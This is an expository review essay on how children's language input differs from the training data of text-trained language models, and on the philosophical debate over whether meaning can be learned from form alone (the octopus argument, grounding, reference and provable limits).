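# Spoken and written input in language learning: can text-trained models substitute for situated communicative interaction?

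## What children hear and what language models read

Children learn a first language, spoken or signed, within a few years and with little explicit teaching. They learn it among the people they live with. For example, a parent names a cup they can both see, waits, and responds to whatever the child does next. Child-directed speech is speech addressed to a child, usually in short, simple and repetitive utterances. Situated communicative interaction is a broader term for any exchange in which the partners share surroundings, have purposes and respond to each other.

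Language models learn differently. A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words, and developers build one mainly by having it predict words in an enormous collection of written text. The best models are now so fluent that linguists and psychologists use them in arguments about how children learn, while philosophers and engineers argue over whether the models understand anything. Both debates depend partly on how much the models' input actually differs from children's.

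### How a language model learns

Training starts with a program whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, have random values. GPT-2 small, a model that many researchers use for experiments, has 124 million of them. The training procedure feeds in a stretch of text, say *The dog is chasing the*, and the program gives every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose it gives *cat* 0.30 and *ball* 0.05, and the next word in the text is *ball*. The error, which researchers call the word's surprisal, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next word, here −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If the word had been *cat*, it would have been 1.2. The procedure then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have made *ball* more probable, and shifts every parameter a little in that direction. Afterwards *ball* might have a probability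 of 0.06 and a surprisal of 2.8.

Pretraining, the long first stage of training, repeats this step at every position in the collection. Some models learn from a variant of the task in which they fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, doubt that this variant suits the study of children, because speakers have to produce sentences and these models cannot.

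The program learns about the word *dog* from the words that occur near it, without encountering a dog. Learning from patterns of this sort is called distributional learning. *Dog* and *puppy* both appear after *feed the* and before *barked*, so a program that makes similar predictions around the two words will make smaller errors than one that treats them as unrelated. The program learns grammar the same way. After *the dogs*, English text continues with *are* far more often than with *is*, and a program that has learned this pattern predicts better. Infants also use statistics of this kind, but on sounds, and while much else is going on around them.

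### Amount

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives rough bounds on a child's language input. The upper bound is about a million words a month, counting the language that people around the child produce. The lower bound, for children in settings with little talk, is about 100,000.

Researchers estimate how many words children hear by recording some children, transcribing the speech, counting the words per hour and multiplying by the hours a child is awake. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) used hand-made transcripts of 42 children from two earlier studies to estimate an average of 1,537 words an hour. At twelve waking hours a day, or about 365 a month, that is roughly 561,000 words a month. The method assumes that the rate stays level as the child grows. Frank checked this against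 four other sets of recordings, and none showed a significant trend with age.

Two further sources give ranges in different units. Dupoux (2018), in *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how much speech a child has heard by age four, and Montag, Jones and Smith (2018), in *Quantity and Diversity*, reported the lowest and highest numbers of words per day. The table puts all the figures on one scale, assuming a constant daily rate.

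| Estimate | Words a day | Words by age five |
|---|---|---|
| Montag and colleagues, least-addressed children | 2,000 | 4 million |
| Frank (2023), lower bound | 3,300 | 6 million |
| Dupoux, lowest community | 5,500 | 10 million |
| Frank (2026), average | 18,400 | 34 million |
| Dupoux, highest community | 30,000 | 55 million |
| Frank (2023), upper bound | 33,000 | 60 million |
| Montag and colleagues, most-addressed children | 50,000 | 91 million |

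"10 to 100 million words in early childhood" is a fair summary, though some children hear fewer. Part of the range reflects real differences between children. In Frank's 2026 data, a child one standard deviation above the average hears 1.71 times as many words as the average child. Communities differ by more than that. The low figure in Dupoux comes from a Mayan group, and Dupoux also cites a study of the Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon, in which adults spoke to a child for less than one minute per waking hour.

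The rest of the variation comes from how researchers count words. Some include overheard speech, meaning speech the child can hear but that is meant for someone else, and others don't. The number of hours of speech they assume per day matters as much. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018) makes two projections to age eighteen, one assuming 1,800 words an hour for twelve hours a day and the other 600 words an hour for eight. The totals are 142 million and 32 million words, which differ by a factor of 4.5 although both sets of assumptions are defensible.

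Recording itself adds error. Many teams now put a small recorder on the child for a whole day, often 8 to 16 hours, because families behave differently during a short visit from a researcher. That is too much audio to transcribe by hand, so software sorts it by speaker (the child, other children, women and men) and estimates the amount of talk. *Fifteen Years of Child-Centered Long-Form Recordings* (Peurey, Lavechin and colleagues, 2025) describes how this fails when families leave the recorder on a table, the television stays on, or the software mistakes a sibling's voice for the child's. A review of 33 accuracy studies of the most common commercial system found that 59% of the stretches it assigned to a type of speaker were assigned correctly, and that it detected 64% of the stretches that belonged to a given type. In some of the studies it detected only 11%. Two USB recorders that looked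 identical gave accuracy scores of 45% and 68% on the same audio.

Researchers who train models on audio measure input in hours instead of words. *BabySLM* (Lavechin, Sy and colleagues, 2023) gives 300 to 1,000 hours of speech a year for children learning American English, which is consistent with 1,537 words per waking hour. One of its corpora has about 1.2 million words in 128 hours of speech, or some 9,400 words per hour of talking. At that speed, Frank's average child hears about 720 hours of speech a year, or ten minutes in each waking hour.

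This uncertainty is small compared with the gap between children and language models. Frank's 2023 article lists 5 × 10¹¹ tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, and 10¹² for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, give 10¹² to 10¹³ words as common for modern models. Token counts run higher than word counts because a token can be a word, a punctuation mark or a piece of a word. The 24 million words of children's conversations that Frank used in 2026 came to about 47 million tokens, but a factor of two hardly matters here. At 561,000 words a month, a child would take about 150,000 years to hear a trillion words. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, in *Brains over Bots*, estimated that a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. Even a twenty-year-old who has read two or three books a week has heard or read at most about 4 ×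 10⁸ words on Frank's estimate, less than a thousandth of what is common for modern models.

Small research models trained on 10 or 100 million words come closer to the amount of language a child hears. However, their developers usually train them on the same text several times. Bazin and colleagues count between 3 and 10 passes in most of the studies they reviewed, whereas a child hears each utterance once. Organisers of that research have replied that people can keep learning from their memories of what they heard. Bazin and colleagues object that this adds a strong assumption about the child's mind without support.

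### Medium

In a text file, spaces separate the words, but spoken words run together without clear acoustic markers between them. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) gives this as one reason why software has trouble even counting the words in a recording. A child has to find the words before learning anything about them. The same word also sounds different from one speaker to the next, and at home it may be half-articulated, spoken from across the room or partly covered by other voices.

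Writing leaves out information as well as noise. According to Chrupała's *Putting Natural in Natural Language Processing* (2023), it omits the speaker's identity and mood, tempo and loudness, most intonation and rhythm, and the gestures and facial expressions that accompany the words. Editing usually removes hesitations, false starts and repairs. No sign language has a widely used writing system, so the input of a deaf child learning to sign has no textual equivalent.

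Chrupała concludes from this that language acquisition research using only written data has "highly questionable" relevance to how babies learn language. The criticism applies even to models trained on transcripts of real family conversations, since the transcriber has already identified the words. How much this matters probably depends on the claim. The criticism is close to fatal for a theory of how infants get from sound to words, but less serious for a claim about whether word order is learnable once a learner has some words.

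Speech and text also make different demands on a learning algorithm. Models have learned well from unlabelled text for decades, but when Chrupała wrote, models that learn from unlabelled sound had had only recent and limited success. The sound models improved when they could also use what was visible while someone was talking. Pictures helped text models in some cases but did not seem crucial. Visual information may therefore be much more important for learning from speech than from text, and children start with speech or sign.

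### Register

Even apart from sound, the words children hear differ from the words in print. Montag and colleagues examined 6.5 million words of American speech to children under five. The most common 1% of distinct words made up 82% of everything said, and the top 5% made up 95%. *You* occurred about 309,000 times, *bridge* 443 times, and *snowboard* once. All natural language is skewed in this way, with a few very frequent words and many rare ones. A child therefore hears most words only rarely, and more talk brings both more repetition and more new words.

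Picture books are a good test of what writing adds because the children who hear them are the same age as those in the speech recordings. In *Language input from child-directed speech and children's picture books are different*, Montag, Jones and Smith describe a collection of the text of 100 picture books that caregivers might read to children who cannot yet read. In *The words children hear* (2015), the same researchers compared picture books with child-directed speech. Words repeat more in longer samples, so the number of distinct words divided by the total falls with length. A small collection of books would therefore look more varied than a large collection of speech simply because it was smaller. To avoid this, the researchers compared samples of equal size. The books had more distinct words at every size, and single books generally had more than conversations of the same length.

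Dawson, Hsiao and colleagues (2021), in *Features of lexical richness in children's books*, repeated the comparison with 160 British titles, about 320,000 words, against 3.85 million words of British speech to children. The books again had the more varied vocabulary, based on averages of a hundred random draws at each sample size from 100 to 50,000 words. A larger share of the words in books were rare, and a larger share were content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives rather than grammatical words such as *the* or *of*. Nouns and adjectives were more common in books, and pronouns were more common in speech. The words most typical of books were longer, more abstract, more emotionally charged and usually learned later. Dawson and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that passives and relative clauses are more frequent in picture books, and questions are more frequent in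 speech. According to *The Children and Young People's Books Lexicon (CYP-LEX)*, a later study of books for older children, there is strong scientific consensus that the language of picture books is richer than the speech pre-readers hear.

The likely explanation is that a speaker can say *put it there* and point, while a writer has to name the thing and the place. If books for toddlers already differ this much from talk to toddlers, then encyclopedia articles and news, which are a large part of the text models are trained on, must differ a good deal more, although the picture-book studies did not measure that difference.

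The two categories overlap, since many children hear books read aloud from an early age. A realistic model of a child's input should therefore include some written language, but Bazin and colleagues found no agreement on how much. In the studies they surveyed, transcribed speech made up anywhere from 0% to 100% of the training text.

### Setting

When a caregiver says *red* while holding up a red block, the child hears the word and sees something to attach it to. This link between words and perception, action or things in the world is called grounding. The caregiver also has an aim, perhaps to have the block handed over, and this communicative intent is often clear from the situation. If the child misunderstands, the caregiver can rephrase. This is a contingent response, meaning that its timing and content depend on what the learner has just done or said.

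A model in pretraining has none of this. Frank's 2023 article describes models as predicting text from decontextualised sources "with no opportunity to interact or intervene". The text is the same whatever the model outputs. Dupoux uses the engineering term "open loop" for learning from a fixed series of inputs like this. In a closed loop, the learner's behaviour changes what comes next. Dupoux defends studying the open loop anyway, as a worst case that shows what a child could learn from parents who have other priorities than teaching language.

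Some of a child's input is not interactive, such as overheard speech and television. Bazin and colleagues remark that words from a screen may not carry the same weight as words from a parent who points and looks. After pretraining, developers now also train language models with human judgements of their answers, and Frank suspected in 2023 that this stage explained why products like ChatGPT respond suitably in conversation.

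Children's input therefore differs from models' in amount, medium, register and setting all at once, and we cannot tell from the raw gap in data alone what effect each difference has. Frank proposed three explanations for children's efficiency, any or all of which might hold. Evolution may have given infants a head start, their senses may supply grounding, and their input may help because it comes through social interaction. Frank also warned that some of the gap may come from the testing, because researchers give models complex reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with a lot of support. Separating these explanations requires studies that change one difference at a time.

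### Common measures: CHILDES, the CDI and minimal pairs

Most such studies draw on the same few resources, including CHILDES, a public archive of transcribed conversations with children. Its English part has about 29 million words, fewer than a child who is spoken to a lot hears by age five and far too few to train a large model. The transcripts come from many separate projects, often with only a few hours per child, and many record play sessions or meals. A significant part of CHILDES is the children's own speech, as Bazin and colleagues point out, though researchers often describe it as child-directed speech. Frank deliberately kept the children's speech in the 2026 training data, reasoning that half of a conversation makes unnatural text.

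The standard measure of children's progress is the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory (CDI), a checklist on which parents mark the words their child knows. The American English form for toddlers has about 680 words. With enough checklists, researchers can compute a word's age of acquisition, the age at which half of children say it, and test whether the words children learn early are also easier for a model to predict. Parents report what a child says more reliably than what a child understands. Frank notes that a score also depends on how talkative the child is, not just on vocabulary.

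Researchers need another method for grammar because they can't give a parent's checklist to a model. They usually use the minimal-pair test, which compares two sentences that are identical except for one grammatical point. An example from Lavechin and colleagues is *The prince needs the princess* against *The prince need the princess*. A next-word model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the sentence. The model scores a point if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, and guessing would give 50%. The most widely used sets of pairs are BLiMP and Zorro. Zorro has a limited vocabulary so that a model trained on a child's input has a chance of knowing the words.

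Researchers disagree about what a high score proves. Bazin and colleagues cite an objection from Leivada and colleagues that people can judge a single sentence without seeing its ungrammatical twin, so models face an easier task than the one linguists give people. Hu and colleagues object that a sentence's probability depends first of all on its meaning, and an odd but grammatical sentence can be very improbable. This is a good reason to keep the two sentences nearly identical and not to read their probabilities as grammaticality ratings. Word statistics can also distort scores. When Lavechin and colleagues trained a small model on transcripts of family talk, its score fell to 45%, below chance, over the first 75,000 words. They traced the drop to which words happened to occur together in the pairs that tested noun-verb order.

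### Two questions that are easy to run together

One question is whether a text-trained model can stand in for a child in a theory of learning. If a model with no built-in grammar learned English grammar from the quantity of transcripts a child hears, it would show that the word sequences contain enough information and that a general-purpose learner can extract it, but not that children learn grammar that way. Bazin and colleagues stress that linguistics studies the human mind while computer science studies computational systems, and that any inference from one to the other needs assumptions that someone has to defend. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because the fault may lie in the data, the model's design or the test. The amount of training text is decisive for this question, because a model's performance after a trillion words shows little about what can be learned from 30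 million.

The other question is whether a machine, or anything else, can gain understanding from text alone. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) describes asking students what the word *red* means. They answer that it is a colour or a wavelength of light, and Kennington replies that small children identify red things without knowing either fact. On Kennington's view, people learn what *red* means by experiencing red things, and a definition only tries to describe that. If this is right, even a model that has read everything about red lacks something that experience gives people. If it is wrong, enough text might make up for the missing experience, and it would not matter that no child could read that much.

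These questions can have different answers. A model might understand what it reads yet be useless for explaining how toddlers learn, and a small model might learn words in roughly the order toddlers do without understanding any of them. Evidence from infants bears directly on how children learn, but it bears on machine understanding only if machines must come to understand language the way children do.

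## Arguments that understanding needs situated communication, and the replies

The claim that language learning needs situated communicative interaction can be read in three ways. The first is that children do in fact learn this way, which few people dispute. The second is that no learner, human or machine, could come to understand language in any other way. The third, more modest than the second, is that learning without interaction is possible but takes far more data. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, defends text-trained models as possible models of adult understanding but sets learning aside, because children do not learn by reading the internet and predicting each word. The philosophical dispute is about whether interaction is necessary, though people often cite facts about children as if they settled it.

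### What the surroundings give a child

Beuls and Van Eecke (2024), in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?*, attribute children's language learning to two sets of skills that the psychologist Michael Tomasello named intention reading and pattern finding. Intention reading includes sharing attention with someone, directing their attention by pointing, and working out what a speaker is trying to achieve. Pattern finding, which includes distributional learning, means noticing what utterances and situations have in common and generalising from it.

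Suppose a child's stuffed bear drops out of sight and a parent says *bear gone*. The child knows no words yet, so only the situation can suggest a meaning. The child guesses that the parent is remarking on the bear's disappearance and stores the whole string of sounds with the whole event, not yet knowing that the utterance has parts. Beuls and Van Eecke call this pairing a holophrastic construction, where a construction is any learned pairing of a form with a meaning.

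Later a ball rolls away and the parent says *ball gone*. As with the earlier *bear gone*, the child hears *gone* when a toy disappears, but the toy and the word for it are different. By comparing the utterances and the events, the child can conclude that *bear* means the bear, *ball* means the ball, and *X gone* means that X has disappeared, where X is an open slot. Then a caregiver who wants the bear says *gimme bear*. Because the child already knows *bear*, it is easier to work out that the rest probably expresses the request, and the child learns *gimme X*. After three utterances the child has two words and two reusable patterns, enough to understand *gimme ball* without having heard it.

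A learner who had only the strings *bear gone*, *ball gone* and *gimme bear*, without the situations in which they were said, could still notice that *bear* and *ball* both come before *gone*, and could predict that *gimme ball* is a likely phrase. That is a good start on the grammar. But nothing in the three strings connects *ball* with a round toy, or shows that *gimme* makes a request while *gone* reports an event.

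The example depends more on shared surroundings than on interaction. The child never has to answer, so another child who saw the toys and overheard the same words might reach the same conclusions. Interaction becomes more important when a guess is wrong. Beuls and Van Eecke describe a Flemish toddler, aged two years and two months, who had heard adults say *goed weekend* ("have a good weekend") on leaving the day-care centre. At home the toddler began to say it before leaving the room for a few minutes, having recognised it as a farewell without knowing about weekends. On their account, such errors fade through use, because constructions that help communication grow stronger and those that hinder it change their function or disappear.

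Beuls and Van Eecke conclude from this picture of children that machines need more than word statistics from text to learn language as humans do. They attribute several faults of large models to their reliance on text, and describe experiments with software agents that learn through exchanges instead. One of their reasons is that speakers do not put their whole intention into words. If a colleague mentions that the laboratory door was locked this morning, listeners infer that it is usually open, because otherwise the colleague would have had no reason to mention it. A model that learns from text gets the sentence without the situation that prompted it. This is a handicap, though perhaps not a complete one, because written dialogue also includes replies such as *isn't it usually open?*, which can hint at the reason for a remark.

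### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, however much form it gets. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, whose pairs (e, i) each link an expression e to a communicative intent i that someone can use e to evoke. In their account, understanding e means recovering i.

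A speaker's intent differs from the standing meaning of an expression, which stays the same in every use. *Napoleon* has a standing meaning, but someone who says *the photographer asked me to do a Napoleon* means a pose with one hand inside the coat. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) traces the distinction to the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice. Bender and Koller hold that form alone reveals neither kind of meaning.

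Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

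The octopus manages small talk well, because these exchanges are mostly social and only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how B got on with it. The octopus cannot build a catapult, since it does not know what *rope* or *coconut* refer to. It replies with the sort of praise B used to give similar messages, and A may be satisfied, but only because A reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no useful answer. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and it produced the response "You're not going to get away with this!"

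The reasoning behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which lie outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to recover the relation.

If meaning is by definition a link to intents, a collection of text contains only one end of each link. The conclusion still needs the third premise, because one end of a link may reveal a lot about the other. Bender and Koller describe the messages on the cable as a projection of A's and B's intents into linguistic form. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, also call text a projection, in their case of how people use concepts, but draw the opposite conclusion. Astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced those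 movements. Piantadosi and Hill also cite Packard and colleagues (1980), who showed mathematically that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the original survives in text, which a definition of meaning cannot settle.

The definition does protect the conclusion from some evidence. Bender and Koller consider programs that learn to translate from two separate collections of text, with no sentence paired with its translation. They write that if such programs became as accurate as those that learn from paired sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They answer that accurate translation may not require understanding after all. A critic could fairly ask what kind of success would count as evidence of understanding if this one would not.

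Bender and Koller also predict that the octopus will eventually give itself away, and this prediction does not depend on any definition. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, observe that language models often give plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult, and they retell the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to need an endless memory of messages and replies because people keep having new things to say, but a model that generalises does not need one.

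The success of current chatbots does not refute this argument, which covers only systems that learn solely by predicting strings. Its proponents accept that a system can learn some meaning when its data pair text with something else, such as photographs or records of whether a conversation succeeded. Developers now also train most chatbots on human judgements, and many on images.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) groups the replies much as they were grouped several years earlier. One is that meaning does not require reference, another is that models inherit reference from the people who wrote their training text, and a third is that the question should be settled by examining models' internal states. The overview also cites a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers in which about half thought that text alone could give a model some non-trivial understanding of language.

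### Whether meaning is a link to intents or things

Piantadosi and Hill argue that the octopus story assumes, but does not show, that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. People understand *justice*, which has no object to point at, and *aphid-sized accordion*, which names nothing that exists. Even *postage stamp* does not depend on a fixed set of objects. A country could print its stamps on clear glass or sell and track them entirely online, and people would still recognise them as stamps, because someone still pays for them and attaches them to letters to get the letters delivered.

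On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mostly in how its concept relates to other concepts. The concept of a stamp, for example, is related to payment, letters and delivery, so when credit cards appeared, everybody knew at once that they could be used to buy stamps. Text is full of clues to such relations. The octopus therefore knows a good deal about coconuts and lacks only the part of the concept that covers their appearance, much as people who had never heard of H₂O lacked one part of the concept of water. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, but they expect that a machine with perception and agency like ours might have the richest understanding.

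Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a difficulty for any theory on which relations between words are enough for understanding. Indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally consistent, so something has to pick out the one that fits our world. For example, a learner can read that the heart is on the left and that most people write with the right hand, and can reason correctly from these facts. If the learner had left and right reversed throughout, no sentence of this sort would expose the mistake, but seeing a person hold a pen would.

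Piantadosi and Hill respond separately to the objection about intent. They argue that a model's sentences come from internal states that have conceptual roles, and therefore express those states. They also think large models probably do some implicit planning, but this was an opinion about models in 2022, and they did not test for planning.

Pavlick questions whether meaning needs communicative intent. Someone could invent a private notation to solve a problem and never show it to anyone, and the symbols would still mean something to the inventor. A philosophical tradition going back several decades therefore treats calculation, rather than communication, as the basic use of symbols. According to Pavlick, arguably the dominant view among linguists and cognitive scientists is that meaning is largely a product of computation inside the mind. If that is right, whether a model's words have meaning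 depends on how its internal states work, not on whether it intends to communicate. Pavlick aims only to show that informed people can disagree about this theory, which is enough to stop the octopus argument from ruling models out in advance.

Part of this dispute is about the word *meaning*. A model might represent how stamps relate to letters and still be poor at working out why a colleague mentioned a locked door. Both sides could agree on every fact about this model, yet Piantadosi and Hill would say that it grasps some meaning, and Bender and Koller would say that it has learned only a reflection of meaning. Their substantive disagreement is about whether the ability to recover intentions can develop from the conceptual relations in text, and this can be tested.

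### Whether text is only form

Another reply accepts that meaning involves a link to the world but argues that text has one. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask readers to imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence *Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete*, and a logic student, Luke, who sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

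Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and his only substantial belief from it is true of Gödel instead. His word *Peano* still refers to Peano, so experience and accurate beliefs cannot be what connects the word to the person. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that the word's history makes this connection, through a chain of uses from speakers like Luke back to the person who bore the name. Putnam added that speakers can rely on experts. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with *elm*, because other people know the difference. Philosophers call this view externalism.

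Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's training text consists of forms with histories. If the model belongs to the community that uses the name, its *Peano* refers to Peano, as Luke's does, though neither has met him. They leave open whether the model itself refers to anything. They also note that Bender and Koller ask whether a model can *learn* the relation between words and meaning, whereas they ask only whether its words refer. Luke's case shows that reference requires little, so a model's words could refer to Peano even if the model understood almost nothing about him.

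Mandelkern and Linzen also do not claim to have shown that models belong to the speech community. Belonging may require at least a slight intention to use a word as others use it, and they consider it an open question whether a model can have such an intention. They warn against setting a higher standard for models than for small children, who cannot explain what a speech community is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that outputs need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, that models cannot plausibly have these intentions, and that appealing to deference does not avoid the problem. Both sides treat intention as the deciding issue, so neither can settle the question by pointing to the fluency of the text.

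Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to send messages such as *Get me out of here!*, and most people would probably say that his words refer to things outside. The case is a good argument against the need for shared surroundings, but a weaker one against the need for interaction. People answer Izzy, and he wants something from them, whereas a model in pretraining receives no replies. Our confidence that his words refer may therefore come from the interaction that the model lacks. Butlin, whom Mandelkern and Linzen cite, argues that externalism supports the view that chatbots' words refer, but not that those of language models as such do.

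Much of the confusion comes from the word *grounding*, which Coelho Mollo and Millière found in use for five different links.

| Kind of grounding | What the word or internal state connects to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The thing itself | *Paris* and the city |
| Sensorimotor | Sights, sounds and movements as the same system represents them | *Football* and the movement of kicking |
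| Relational | Other words | *Bachelor* and *unmarried* |
| Communicative | What a conversation partner understands | Two people making sure they mean the same dog |
| Epistemic | Stored facts | A medical program's rules about infections |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the basic problem, because every other kind connects one representation to another without explaining how any of them came to be about the world. To show that sensory data do not automatically solve it, they imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model would have rich sensorimotor grounding but, like a text model, would learn only from the traces of other people's contact with the world. They accept that the recordings contain much more information about the world than text does,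 but treat this as a difference of degree.

Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, though it can do so indirectly, as most people's thoughts about enriched uranium do. It must also have a history that gives it the function of carrying that information, so that it can be wrong. Text prediction meets the first condition through the people who wrote the text. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later stage of training in which people rank a model's answers, partly for truthfulness. A reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model is then trained to get high scores from it. Its success therefore depends partly on the facts, but only as far as the raters know them.

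This defence of text-trained models partly concedes the importance of interaction, because its best case for reference is a learner whose own output gets a response, which is a thin form of interaction without shared surroundings. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the positions on the board, and these states affect the moves they predict. Board games have strict rules, however, so it is hard to know how far the result applies to conversation. Coelho Mollo and Millière also state that grounded internal states would not by themselves amount to understanding.

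They conclude that reference depends on whether internal states persisted through training because they carried information useful for success, and that neither images nor a robot body is necessary or sufficient for it. By contrast, *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* argues that efforts to ground language in vision, action or dialogue often fall short of full grounding. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, since the second largely concerns perceptual and bodily experience. *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use* gives up the search for links between words and objects, and adopts an account in which words constrain what people do together, more like traffic signals than labels. On this account, a model could lack a referent for *coconut* without missing anything essential, but it would miss what words are for if it took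 no part in any joint activity.

### What text can provably reveal

In Bender and Koller's second thought experiment, a model learns from all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub and then has to run a program. They think it would fail, because code does not state what it does when it runs. Colleagues objected that some code does, because programmers write tests asserting, for example, that 2+2 equals 4, and these assertions tend to be true. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner able to recognise and interpret these tests would have partial grounding. Ordinary language has similar statements, such as *this cat is the cat that Mary owns*.

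Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how far assertions can take a learner. They gave an idealised learner an oracle, which is better than any collection of text. The learner names two expressions, e and e′, and a context κ, meaning the text before and after them. The oracle truthfully answers whether they have the same value there:

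ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise,

where ⟦e | κ⟧ stands for the value of e in κ. Using finitely many questions, the learner has to turn each expression into a representation. A separate procedure, which cannot consult the oracle, then receives two representations and a context and must decide whether the expressions have the same value there. Assertions suffice for a class of languages if one learner can manage this for every language in the class.

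Judgments of whether two expressions are equal are enough to learn which expressions share a value when each expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. Merrill and colleagues call such languages strongly transparent, and simple arithmetic is an example. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks whether each one equals the expression in question. For *2+2* the first match is *4*, and for *1+3* it is also *4*. If the learner represents every expression by the position of its first match, two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value. The search always ends, because in the worst case the expression matches itself. The learner then has the relations between expressions that conceptual role theory requires, but it has had no contact with quantities.

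Problems arise when an expression's value depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of small programs that check whether n is less than M. Each program includes its own value of n but not the value of M, which is the same throughout the language and may be any whole number or infinity. The learner must represent the check and the word *True* so that the procedure can decide, for any n, whether the two have the same value.

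Suppose M is infinite and the learner asks about n = 5, n = 100 and n = 10,000. Each time, the oracle confirms that the check equals *True*, as it would if M were 10,001. The learner therefore produces the same representations for both values of M, and the procedure has to give the same verdict for n = 20,000. But 20,000 is less than infinity and not less than 10,001, so the verdict is wrong for one value of M. Further questions do not help, because M might always lie just beyond the largest n the learner has tried.

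The proof is sound, but its consequences for language depend on its assumptions. Some favour the learner, which gets a true answer to every question, something no real text provides. Another is very strict, requiring that the learner never make a mistake, however large n becomes. If n could not exceed 1,000, the learner could find all it needed to know about M with about ten questions by repeatedly halving the range. People who understand a language also make errors, and Merrill and colleagues suggest studying a more tolerant definition. Their framework lets the value of an expression depend on the surrounding text but not on the state of the world. They expect dependence on the world to make natural language harder than their examples, though they do not prove anything about natural language. Pavlick objects to an impossibility proof of this type because it treats meaning as reference, which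 Pavlick considers incompatible with contemporary models of human meaning.

The theorem does not favour interaction over text either. The learner already chooses its own questions and always gets a relevant, honest answer, unlike the reader of a fixed text. A person who could ask only whether two expressions were equal would fail in the same way. Finding out M itself would help, just as seeing the bear helps the child.

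### Whether interaction is necessary or only saves data

Experiments suggest that, in some narrow areas, models trained on text need little further input from the world. Pavlick describes a study in which researchers gave language models the names of some colours with the numerical codes that computers use for them. The examples covered the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red. The largest models could then match names to codes for colours far from those shades, such as navy, far from perfectly but well above chance. Apparently they had already learned from text how colours relate to each other, and needed only a few examples to link those relations to the codes. Pavlick compares this to someone lost in the woods who can work out south and west after learning which way north and east are.

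The codes are text, and the web contains many lists of colours with their codes, so the models may have memorised some of the answers. The same researchers also tested directions, using small maps made of text characters. GPT-3 could still apply direction words when the researchers rotated the maps, which makes simple recall a less likely explanation. However, colours and directions are unusually orderly subjects. Blind people's knowledge of colour is a better guide to what human learners can do without seeing.

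The results are consistent with text teaching how words relate and a small amount of contact with the world fixing what they refer to. *Language writ large* likewise suggests that some of the apparent depth of models' output comes from constraints inherent in language at large scale, but it maintains that models completely lack sensorimotor grounding.

Beuls and Van Eecke argue that the models need enormous amounts of data because they learn indirectly. A model has to infer facts about the world from their slight effects on which words occur together, whereas the child in the bear example sees the toy. This is plausible, but the difference in word counts does not measure how much situated interaction would reduce the data needed. Beuls and Van Eecke themselves call the comparison virtually meaningless, because text and situated interaction are different kinds of input. The bear example also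 leaves unclear how much of any reduction would come from a responsive partner and how much from seeing the bear.

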